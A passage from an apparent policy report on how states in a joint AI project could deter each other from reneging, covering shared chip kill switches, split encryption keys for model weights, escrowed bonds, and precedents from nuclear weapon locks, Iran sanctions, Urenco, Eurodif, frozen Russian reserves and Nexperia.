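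Such threats are harder to carry out when several members must agree to stop the chips. If the chips need license signatures from six of the nine founders, four have to refuse before the chips stop. Suppose each founder independently has a 2% chance per year of refusing without good cause. The chance of a wrongful shutdown is then about 17% a year if one refusal is enough, and close to zero if four are needed.

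A higher threshold also weakens the punishment for a real breach. Suppose the United States reneges and each of its eight partners is 60% likely to refuse to sign. The chance that at least four refuse is 83%, above the 71% needed for deterrence in the example, but the chance that at least five refuse is only 59%. Four refusals is therefore the best threshold in this case. However, four average founders together own only 7.5% of the project, and they could still stop it to win concessions.

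Threatening a shutdown is not always blackmail. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states could give each other a veto over compute, mainly so that those falling behind could press the leaders to slow down or share technology. In a joint project, a member could enforce the agreement by threatening a shutdown unless it gets the share it was promised. But the threat would work equally well if the member reneged and demanded a larger share.

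If permissions expire before the members agree on new terms, every chip locks. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. The same report therefore suggests letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing terms. But if there are only three voting blocs, two of them can threaten to withhold an extension from the third.

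Another option is to limit the shutdown veto to chips used for AI research and development, while chips that run finished models for hospitals or power grids keep working under fixed rules. Members would then lose less by carrying out a justified shutdown, which would make the threat more believable. The United States would still lose what it most wanted from reneging, as long as nobody could convert the exempted chips to research.

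### Weights in use

Dividing the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Chips ordinarily need readable weights to run a model, so once six members have supplied their shares of the key, the decrypted weights are in the memory of the machines running the model. Whoever controls those machines may be able to copy the weights. The partners cannot undo this by withdrawing their shares, but they can try to withhold the next version of the model from the state that took the copy.

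Training has the same problem, because it produces the weights in readable form before anyone can encrypt them. If the main training site is in the United States, the six-of-nine rule protects the partners only when something else prevents copying there.

Hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed solution. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip and its memory sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. The enclosure wipes the secrets inside if someone tampers with it, and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The founders could send their key shares only to enclosures like these, so that no government's staff would see the readable weights.

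Such chips could also reduce the need for hostages. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state could receive a shared model on its own protected chips and use it privately. The recipient could not extract the weights, and the supplier could not take the model back. In the example with states A and B, B would keep a working model even if A reneged, but B would miss out on later versions and would need enough compute of its own.

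Protecting weights is harder than protecting a kill switch. A state that defeats the switch on a few chips gains little, because training or running frontier models at scale takes many thousands of chips. But the same report warns that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

The members would also have to trust whoever makes the chips. A hidden flaw could let the manufacturer's government ignore the kill switch or turn off its partners' machines. The report suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. It also suggests testing random samples of finished devices. If inspectors test one in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Sampling is therefore useful against large-scale cheating, but much less useful when cheating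 requires only one device.

### How ready the technology is

Secret sharing is an established technique, but the hardware this plan needs is not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. It places guarantee processors and off-switches built into chips in the third category, for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. A related idea, in which a large training run cannot begin until several governments have signed for it, is in the lowest category. Nobody has built a prototype of it or settled what should happen when a government fails to respond.

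Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A joint project that bought new chips for its own sites could skip most of the second stage, but older and privately owned chips would still have no switch.

Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's H100, for example, has built-in keys and can prove to a remote party which software it started with. Ansari finds a substantial but narrowing gap between such commercial features and something that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Petrie designs mainly against a secret, well-funded private group, and treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as a more ambitious case. A host state would have the chips, the experts and the time, so it may be able to defeat a switch.

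Ansari argues that the hardware should be required to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, not to be unbreakable. This could be enough for a kill switch if the partners learned of the tampering early and could still respond in other ways, such as withholding new chips. It is less reassuring for model weights, since a state that tampers may already have copied them by the time its partners find out.

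Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown because it gives so much leverage to whoever controls it, and finds that proposals to share that control among several countries lack detailed designs.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces. One purpose, according to a National Security Archive summary, was to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon".

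In an attached memo, the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, ranked four possible aims for weapon locks by technical difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single deranged person, and the hardest was to make a weapon useless to a foreign power that seized it. Wiesner wrote that the hardest aim was not yet fully achievable, because it required weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. Guarantee processors that wipe their own secrets have the same aim.

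The locks show that a state can leave something extremely valuable on an ally's territory and still control its use, so they are a good precedent for an American data center abroad to which Washington keeps the key. Under the kill-switch plan, however, foreign governments would hold the codes to machines on American soil. The United States kept the codes to its weapons, and Wiesner pointed out that it could release the codes to American officers in the field whenever it wanted. As Patell and Guest observe, the locks restrain individuals but not the military as a whole, although they do suggest that a weapon can be locked credibly.

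A warhead's lock can also stay closed for decades at no cost because the warhead is kept in storage. A data center has to run every day, so each delayed permission costs money. Breaking the encryption on a model lets a thief make as many copies as there are chips to run them, while breaking the lock on a warhead yields only that warhead.

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory that Moscow still controlled. The Belfer Center judges that Ukraine had the scientific and technological capacity to develop what it lacked fairly quickly. It gave the weapons up instead, and by 1996 all the warheads were in Russia. Moscow's control gave diplomats time to reach a settlement, but it might not have lasted indefinitely. A lock on American data centers could also give the partners some time, but it may not be enough to reach a settlement.

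## Financial bonds and assets in escrow

A bond is a sum of money pledged as a hostage, and it needs no new hardware. Banks already hold money for parties who distrust each other, so the hard part is writing terms that would deter a powerful state from breaking the agreement without tempting anyone else to try to get the money.

### The terms of a bond

In the earlier example, no cash pledge held by B could work. With a 60% chance of forfeiture, the pledge had to be at least $100 billion to deter A, but B would keep any pledge larger than the $70 billion that cooperation was worth to it.

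Escrow removes this obstacle because B no longer has to receive everything that A loses. Suppose A's reneging would cost B $30 billion. If A forfeited its assets, the escrow could pay B $30 billion and send the other $70 billion to a recipient that neither state controls, such as an international vaccine fund. A would still stand to lose $100 billion, but B could gain only $30 billion from a false accusation. B would also lose cooperation worth $70 billion by making one.

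Each member's bond should depend on how much that member could gain by reneging. A hosts the data centers and could take over the whole project. A member without data centers might only be able to sell a stolen copy of the model weights. If the sale would bring in $6 billion and the chance of forfeiture is also 60%, a $10 billion bond is enough. Equal bonds would be easier to negotiate, but they would be too small for A or needlessly large for everyone else.

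Pledging money costs much less than spending it. The escrow can invest the bond and pass the interest to A, so A loses only the difference between that interest and either what the money could have earned elsewhere or what A pays to borrow it. On a $100 billion bond, a difference of one percentage point costs A $1 billion a year.

A state cannot usefully pledge its own debt. If the United States deposited $100 billion of Treasury bonds in escrow and then reneged, it could refuse to make payments on those particular bonds. Gold in a foreign vault or bonds issued by several other governments would be safer, but each of those governments could freeze the bonds it had issued, as Western states froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

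The custodian also has to resist pressure. Like the third party in Schelling's story of the house buyer, it might accept a better offer. A could promise the custodian's government a trade deal or threaten it with sanctions. Splitting the bond among custodians in several countries would force A to sway more than one government.

A custodian has less bargaining power if it only follows instructions. The treaty could list events that outsiders can observe, such as cutting off a partner's access or turning inspectors away, and let a panel of arbitrators decide whether one has occurred. The penalty could then increase with the length of the breach. If a member forfeited $1 billion for each day it withheld access, an 18-day suspension, as long as the American one of June 2026, would cost it $18 billion. A government facing a real security emergency could pay that and stay in the project, while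 a permanent cut-off would use up A's bond in 100 days.

### Three difficulties with escrow

Patell and Guest analyze escrow for a somewhat different promise, that the United States will not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They like that the parties could, in principle, make the amount as large as necessary, but they consider the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today. They also see difficulties with the return date, the amount and the security of the assets.

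If the escrow returns the bond on a fixed date, or once AI reaches an agreed level, the party that posted it can wait, collect the money and then break the promise. Suppose A gets its bond back after ten years and could still gain $60 billion by reneging then. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that gain is worth about $23 billion today, so the bond has made reneging less attractive but may only have postponed it.

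Patell and Guest's main answer is to pledge assets that never have to be returned. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, while still using them remotely for training or inference. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the chips would never be due back, the United States could not wait for their return before reneging. But as with any data center abroad, the owner could stop sending new chips before it reneged.

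They also suggest returning the assets well after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI. This would give other states a limited period of relative safety to negotiate a new international order or catch up. In a joint project, B could use the same period to rebuild some capacity of its own.

It is hard to decide how large the bond should be, because a small one will not deter an aggressive government and a large one may be politically impossible. Powerful AI could also make its owner so rich that a sum that looks enormous today becomes trivial. A $100 billion bond is about 0.3% of America's annual output, but it would be about 0.03% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

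In a footnote, Patell and Guest suggest pledging things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Like Williamson's "ugly" daughter, an original copy of a country's founding document matters a great deal to its owner and is of little use to the holder. But nobody can say how many billions it is worth to a government, and a government willing to dominate the world might accept losing it. They also suggest increasing the escrow as the economy grows. This keeps the bond in proportion, but the poster can refuse to pay each increase.

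A party that posted assets might also take them back if it is much stronger. Patell and Guest propose a partial solution, which is to destroy the assets as soon as the violation begins, but this suits data centers better than money. With a bond, a custodian can instead pay the money out within hours to recipients in many countries. This would prevent theft from the escrow, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could force the recipients to return the money.

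### Assets that lock themselves

Automatically cutting the power to military data centers after a first strike is one form of what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, a penalty that needs no custodian. The assets that lock or deteriorate could also be AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. The parties choose how long the lock lasts and how quickly the assets lose value, so the penalty can be milder than destroying them. For example, a tenth of a state's pledged chips could lock for each week that a violation continued.

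A state could escape the penalty by building new systems without locks. If it doubled its compute every year and had locks only on the chips it owned at signing, the locks would cover half of its compute after one year and an eighth after three. Patell and Guest note that building replacements is expensive, which discourages this somewhat. More speculatively, they suggest that finding unlocked systems could trigger the penalty. The members would then need inspectors who could find those systems, as they would with an ordinary bond.

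### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Patell and Guest cite the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran as a partial precedent, because the penalty took effect unless the Security Council acted to stop it. But a government still had to start the process. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative said that starting it required only a notification of what a participant in the deal "believes constitutes significant non-performance". France's representative told the same meeting that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019. The penalty came six years after the alleged breach began.

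The Europeans triggered snapback only when they were about to lose the power to do so. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that without snapback, the Council would have ended its consideration of Iran's nuclear program on October 18, 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process on August 28, 51 days earlier. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, the three governments said Iran "did not engage seriously" with the offer. A fixed return date can thus push a holder to use a hostage it might otherwise have kept in reserve.

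Sanctions on Iran then returned automatically. A week after the Council failed to continue the relief, Russia and China proposed delaying their return by six months, but the proposal won only four votes, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

China and Russia have since obstructed the penalty in the sanctions committee. In April 2026, according to Security Council Report, they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor violations. The committee also had no agreed chair. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the panel had been empty for a year before the two countries vetoed its mandate in September 2026. By October 1, the United States was seeking a new multilateral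 body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

The dispute also makes the penalty harder to undo. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) describes this problem after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on June 14, 2026, to end more than three months of war. Iran wanted economic relief, but that depended on a Security Council whose members disagree about whether any UN sanctions remain to be lifted. An AI agreement would need a clear rule for releasing frozen assets as part of a settlement. Otherwise, the holders could not offer to return them in exchange for renewed cooperation.

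### Two pledges of money by states

Sanctions relief is only loosely comparable to a bond, but Iran's security account at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal is much closer. In January 1981, Iran freed 52 American hostages, and the United States agreed to release Iranian assets it had frozen. American companies and citizens with claims against Iran had to take them to the tribunal, newly created in The Hague. Iran left part of its released money in the security account to guarantee payment. The tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) quotes the terms in full.

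The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits government deficits, normally to 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, in Council Regulation 1467/97, a euro country that persistently broke the limit would have to hand over a deposit, which could become a fine.

| | Iran's security account | Deposits under the EU's 1997 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Iran | A euro country that fails to correct an excessive deficit |
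| How much | $1 billion at first, then a minimum of $500 million | 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the excess over 3%, up to 0.5% of GDP a year |
| Who keeps it | A Dutch bank, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent | The European Commission |
| What takes money out | A tribunal award against Iran | A decision by EU finance ministers, normally after two years without a correction |
| Who receives it | The successful claimant | Euro countries without excessive deficits |
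| When the rest goes back | After Iran has paid every award | After the country corrects its deficit |

### Why Iran stopped refilling its account

Iran's initial deposit came from assets it already had in American banks. The United States transferred $2.038 billion of these assets to the Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the security account and sent the rest to Iran. When awards later reduced the balance to below $500 million, Iran replenished the account, and the tribunal let it use the account's interest to do so.

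This went on for years, while Iran was at war with Iraq and American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. According to a State Department statement quoted in The Jewish Press, the tribunal resolved about 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years, and Americans received more than $2.5 billion in awards, which the original $1 billion would not have covered.

In November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and Iran refused to add the missing $246 million. It argued that the private claims still pending were worth no more than $62 million before interest, so the account already held enough. Iran also complained that the United States had never had to post a similar guarantee, and it blamed its difficulty in paying on low oil prices, the war with Iraq and American hostility.

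The tribunal rejected these arguments in 2000 because the agreement set a fixed minimum, and the two governments could have chosen a guarantee that shrank over time. The tribunal found Iran in breach but issued no order, because it expected Iran to comply. When Iran did not, the judges formally requested payment in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) and acknowledged that they had no power to enforce their decisions.

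Iran paid the pledge and replenished it for about a decade, and the account compensated the people it was meant for. But Iran forfeited nothing for letting the balance fall, because the agreement set no penalty for that. The United States asked the tribunal for two penalties. It first wanted to pay any money it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, and later wanted Iran's own claims suspended. Mondaq reports that those claims are believed to be worth tens of billions of dollars, so suspending them could have hurt Iran. The tribunal refused both.

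A joint AI project could include such a rule from the beginning. Whenever a member's bond was too small, its share of the project's revenue would go into the bond automatically. This would also help with Patell and Guest's proposal to increase the escrow as AI makes the member richer, at least while the member still wanted its share of the revenue.

The case is good evidence for neutral custody, because the money stayed safe for decades between two hostile governments. But a few billion dollars of commercial debts were at stake, and Algeria and the Netherlands had little to gain by taking the money. It is much weaker evidence that a small state could keep $100 billion from a country on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage.

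### Why the EU never collected a deposit

In 2003, France and Germany had excessive deficits, and the European Commission asked the EU's finance ministers to move both countries a step closer to sanctions. Each country could vote on the other's case. The proposal did not win enough votes, and the ministers suspended the procedure instead. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but the ruling did not give the proposal the votes it lacked.

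The EU then tried something like snapback. Under rules adopted in 2011, a deposit or fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a weighted majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The first serious test came in 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, a little over €2 billion for Spain, but the Commission recommended a fine of zero and the ministers agreed. The new voting rule made no difference because the Commission, which had to propose the penalty, did not want one.

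By the time the EU reformed the rules again in 2024, no country had made a deposit or paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The reform cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, in the hope that a smaller penalty would be easier to impose.

In 2015 the EU managed to fine Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. The fine was small, and investigators could establish the misreporting as a fact. Whether a government has done enough about its deficit is a political judgment, and the finance ministers who make it may one day need leniency themselves. AI partners would probably find it easier to punish a false declaration of chips than a failure to cooperate "in good faith".

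Enforcement was even harder because the EU asks for the deposit only after it has found a breach, when the country is already in dispute with its partners and probably short of cash. Iran's money, by contrast, was in the account before the tribunal heard its first case. A joint AI project should likewise collect its bonds at signing, while every member still wants to join.

### Money compared with data centers

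The members can agree on the value of $10 billion much more easily than on what a data center is worth to its owner. They can forfeit exactly $18 billion for an 18-day suspension, whereas a host that shuts down one hall of a data center may do more or less damage than it intended. Money also needs no power lines or spare parts, so many more countries could serve as custodians. Unlike the chips in the earlier example, it does not lose 30% of its value each year.

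The weakness of a cash bond is that the potential loss stays the same as the gain from reneging grows. Suppose A pledges either $100 billion in cash or $100 billion of chips that make up half of its compute, and has a 60% chance of losing the pledge if it reneges. Suppose also that the gain from reneging is proportional to the compute A has left. If the gain with all its compute rises from $60 billion to $600 billion, A still expects to lose only $60 billion from the cash pledge. With the chips, it expects to lose $60 billion of hardware plus $180 billion of the gain, because a seizure would leave it with only half the compute to exploit its lead.

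Neither pledge would stop A at that point, since $240 billion is still well below $600 billion. But compute is a better pledge against this danger, because a state that wants to dominate others with AI needs chips more than cash. Money is better suited to deterring breaches with a limited payoff, such as late deliveries of chips, short suspensions of access or refused inspections. A bond worth a small fraction of a rich state's income might be enough for those, and the state's partners could collect part of it without ending the project.

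## What states have done when they held each other's assets

No state has yet posted a hostage for an AI agreement, but states have often had valuable property within each other's reach. Four cases resemble a joint AI project in different ways:

- Urenco is a company that three European states set up to enrich uranium, which means concentrating the kind of uranium atom that fuels reactors.
- Eurodif was a French enrichment company that Iran helped to finance.
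- Russia and the West had large investments in each other's economies when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.
- Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and the Dutch government intervened in it in 2025.

None of the owners appears to have meant these assets as hostages when they put them abroad.

| | Urenco | Eurodif | Russia and the West | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed assets | Plants in three countries | Iran's $1 billion loan and 10% share | Russian reserves, Western aircraft and businesses | Dutch headquarters, plants in Europe and China |
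| Who could take them | Each host state | France | Each side | The Dutch and Chinese governments |
| Did this deter? | Perhaps, but other rules mattered more | No | Not the invasion | Not the intervention |
| Outcome | The partnership continues | Iran got money back, but no uranium | Freezes and seizures on both sides | The company has split in two |

### Urenco's plants in three countries

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, when they signed a treaty to collaborate on the technology in Almelo, in the Netherlands, on March 4, 1970. More than 55 years later, none of them has left. Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, lists no withdrawal in its entry *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*. The company they created now has plants at Almelo, at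 Capenhurst in England, at Gronau in Germany and in New Mexico.

For two decades the partners had little property in each other's countries, so the three European plants were weak mutual hostages, even though each host could shut out its partners. Dirk Bannink, who wrote a history of Urenco for the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation center, describes the plants as more or less national until 1993, with Urenco as their joint sales organization. West Germany was the most exposed, because for political reasons it built its pilot plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and it had no plant at home until Gronau opened in 1985.

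The treaty's other rules bound the partners more tightly. Its text, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), forbade any partner to use centrifuges commercially outside the joint companies. A partner had to offer any new commercial research program to those companies first, and could go ahead alone only if they had not accepted within four months. Each partner was entitled to an equal stake. A joint committee decided by unanimous vote on exports, technology transfers and the sites of major plants. No partner could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years.

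One rule directly protected members against hold-up. The joint companies had to do their best to fill every order from a customer in a member country. If they lacked the money to expand, they still had to fill the order as long as the customer's country supplied the missing money. A similar rule in an AI project would let a member without a data center buy more inference compute even if its partners did not want to pay for the added capacity.

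The main articles set no penalty for reneging. A dispute could go to arbitration, but any partner could block it on security grounds. If one of the three partners withdrew, all three would have to negotiate the consequences.

A contract with Brazil tested these rules. Urenco had agreed to supply fuel for two Brazilian reactors from 1981, and it needed a larger plant at Almelo to do so. Brazil was then a military dictatorship outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Dutch parliament wanted stricter controls on the plutonium it could extract from the used fuel. The Dutch could veto exports and physically controlled the plant, so they seemed to be in a strong position to insist on those controls.

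The Dutch gave way in stages. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) reported on February 7 that the Dutch parliament had approved the expansion but still demanded a new agreement with Brazil. It listed several pressures on the Dutch. Britain and West Germany could have claimed "enormous damages" if the Netherlands had blocked the expansion, and they were willing to supply Brazil without the Dutch. Some West German businessmen were disappointed by the approval because they wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau. The Dutch also wanted their share of the profits and some influence over their partners' nuclear exports.

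Bannink adds that both partners threatened not to renew the treaty in 1981. Britain saw no need for a veto of its own. Its energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament in March that the safeguards already negotiated were adequate, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates. In June 1978 the Dutch parliament approved the supply to Brazil.

Controlling the Almelo plant gave the Dutch little power because their partners could manage without it. Urenco eventually chose Capenhurst to enrich the uranium for Brazil. After the dispute, the partners spread their capacity further. In Hansard (1979), Benn describes an agreement on 600 tonnes of annual capacity at Almelo and 400 at Capenhurst, as well as approval for a German company and a future plant at Gronau.

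The separate sites therefore probably helped keep the partners together, but mainly because the partners could use one site in place of another. A host had little to gain from trying to stop work that its partners could continue elsewhere. In a joint AI project, a training site outside the main host state could protect the other members in the same way if it had enough compute to carry on alone and its own readable copy of the weights.

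The partners also had more and more to gain by staying. Centrifuges need about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for work that took 2,500 in the older gas diffusion plants. By Bannink's figures, Urenco's share of the world market grew from 7% in 1985 to about 32% by 2020. A reorganization in 1993 gave each country's shareholders a third of every plant, which made the plants much better hostages. No dispute as serious as the Brazilian one has tested this arrangement. In October 2025 Urenco announced another centrifuge hall at Almelo, to open from 2030, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*.

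A host would also find it hard to exploit a plant it seized, because a separate company makes the centrifuges and the companies that run the plants have no access to the technology inside. The operators might keep a seized plant running for a while, but they could not easily build another.

Joint work also exposed the partners' secrets to theft. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Dutch side of the project and used them for Pakistan's nuclear program. The Netherlands did not officially tell its partners about the theft until June 1979, after almost every newspaper had reported it. That December, a British minister complained that he still had no satisfactory explanation. The partnership survived, but penalizing the Dutch would not have recovered the secrets, just as penalizing a partner in a joint AI project would not recover stolen model weights.

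### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif had a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France, and only French law governed it. Its foreign partners could buy enriched uranium but had no access to the technology. Iran was in a similar position to state B in the earlier example, which pays for shared technology on another state's territory.

In 1974 the shah lent $1 billion to France's Atomic Energy Commission to build Eurodif's enrichment plant. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's enriched uranium, and that Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. Iran also became a shareholder in Eurodif through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif.

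After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government did not at first want nuclear power. Iran stopped its payments and then, in June 1979, announced that it would abandon its nuclear program and buy no more enriched uranium, according to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Eurodif and Sofidif claimed compensation. A Paris court let them freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan, a sum the court provisionally set at nine billion francs, then roughly $2 billion.

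Iran argued that a foreign state's money was immune from being frozen, and an appeal court agreed in 1982. France's highest court overturned that ruling and in 1989 upheld the freeze, because Iran had committed the loan to a commercial project. The loan thus became a hostage only after Iran had cancelled. It could hardly have deterred the cancellation, since French courts took a decade to settle whether it could be frozen, but it did give the French companies security for their claims.

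Iran had no comparable French asset to secure its own claim. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) reports that France acknowledged owing the money but made larger claims against Iran. Pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding French citizens captive, and repayment was one of their demands. Both governments denied any connection. Lawsuits had not settled the loan dispute, but Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* cites unnamed sources who said that the deal to release the last captives in 1988 included a settlement.

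France repaid the loan slowly. An Iranian official said in November 1986 that a first $330 million had arrived (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986), and the total had reached $630 million by September 1989 (MEES, *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations*, 1989). By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. The two governments were close to a final settlement in July 1991 when Iran reportedly asked for enriched uranium, and the talks failed (Los Angeles Times, *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*).

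France and Iran settled at the end of that year in a deal that included no uranium. According to Arms Control Today, Iran received $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this bought about 60% of what the original $1 billion would have bought then. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

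Iran kept its shares but got almost nothing from them. In April 2007, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. France was also withholding Iran's dividends because of UN sanctions.

Both France and Iran were at fault, and Iran broke the contract first. Eurodif also supplied its other partners and exported fuel to almost 100 reactors, so depending on one host can work for decades if relations stay good. But when relations broke down, being a shareholder did not help Iran get what it had paid for. A refund 17 years later would be an even worse remedy for a state in a joint AI project, because the state would have missed many generations of models. It would want compensation it could use at once, such as chips or its own working copy of the model.

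Iran's leaders treated the French refusal as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable, and used it to argue that Iran should enrich uranium itself. A host that cuts off a partner may therefore lead that partner to build a rival program, if it still can.

### Russia's reserves and the West's aircraft

The sums were far larger after Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Russia's central bank had about $630 billion in reserves. Within days the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and other countries froze roughly $300 billion of them, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities and cash for banks and governments. But Russia also had Western property that it could seize.

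| Assets | Owners | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| About $300 billion of central-bank reserves | The Russian state | Western governments froze them but have not confiscated them |
| More than 400 leased aircraft, worth almost $10 billion | Leasing companies, many of them Irish | Russian airlines kept most of them; insurers and Russian buyers later paid some of the owners |
| Foreign companies' businesses in Russia | Private companies | Reuters counted more than $107 billion in write-downs and lost revenue by March 2024 |
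| About €16 billion in Russia belonging to Euroclear's clients | Mainly Western investors | Russia seized about €3 billion |

This exposure did not prevent the invasion, probably in part because Russia did not expect a freeze. Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions but had not publicly said they would freeze the reserves, and they had not done so when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A month into the war, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. Russia had prepared for American sanctions by cutting the dollar's share of its reserves to about 11%, but it kept about a third of them in euros, which suggests that it thought a joint freeze unlikely.

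The Russian government also wanted something that a financial loss could not easily outweigh. It seems to have expected a quick victory, after which other countries might have accepted the result. The loss of $300 billion was bearable because high oil and gas prices gave Russia a current-account surplus of more than $220 billion in 2022. The EU had been getting over 40% of its imported gas from Russia, which gave Moscow a reason to expect restraint and later helped it replace much of the money it had lost.

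The seizures partly offset each other, as in the earlier calculation where each side could capture the other's assets. EU sanctions required leasing companies to end their Russian contracts by March 28, 2022. Russia responded with a law that let its airlines register the leased planes in Russia and keep flying them. Russia also forced many departing companies to sell their businesses at less than half their value, and took temporary control of others, including the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg. Foreign companies lost $107 billion in total, about a third of the value of the frozen reserves, and Russia gained less than that.

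The offset was most exact at Euroclear. After Russia took about €3 billion of its Western clients' cash, Euroclear compensated them in 2025 with roughly the same amount of frozen money belonging to Russian investors. Those private investors bore the loss, rather than either government.

Western governments were in a similar position with the aircraft, which belonged to private companies. In June 2025 London's High Court ruled that the leasing companies could recover their losses under war-risk insurance. Such insurance could make a hostage ineffective, because an insured owner has much less to fear from losing it. States in a joint AI project would want to ban members from insuring their pledged data centers against forfeiture.

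The West's exposure may have had more effect on what happened after the freeze. Ukraine's supporters have long wanted to give it the reserves or lend it money against them. Belgium objected that Russia might retaliate against Euroclear, and that it might have to repay the money itself if it lost in court. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, so that a single member could no longer end it by blocking the six-monthly renewal. But its leaders chose to fund a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by borrowing on the markets, and left the reserves where they were.

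The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling. In September the Russian central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering €200 billion, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

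The EU has not resolved whether to seize the Russian assets. Blackburn (2026), in *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, describes an August letter in which ministers revived the idea but accepted that no member state should bear undue financial risk. Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) appeared nine days later and, as its title shows, still described a deadlock. In November, Euroclear's head, Valérie Urbain, warned that handing over the roughly €185 billion at issue could bankrupt the company, because it makes up more than 80% of the balance sheet (Moskva 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026)). Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets in total at the end of September, according to *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских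 активов* (2026) by the state news agency RIA Novosti.

Fear of retaliation is only one explanation for this restraint. European officials also worry that confiscating the reserves could break international law and lead other central banks to move their reserves out of euros. Keeping the reserves frozen also lets the West offer to return them in peace talks. Still, Belgium's case shows that a holder may be willing to freeze hostage assets but not confiscate them, especially if it would bear most of the risk while others shared the benefit.

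### Nexperia and the two halves of a chipmaker

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. Before the dispute, factories in Germany and Britain made wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, and sent most of them to China for cutting, packaging and testing. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from the plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

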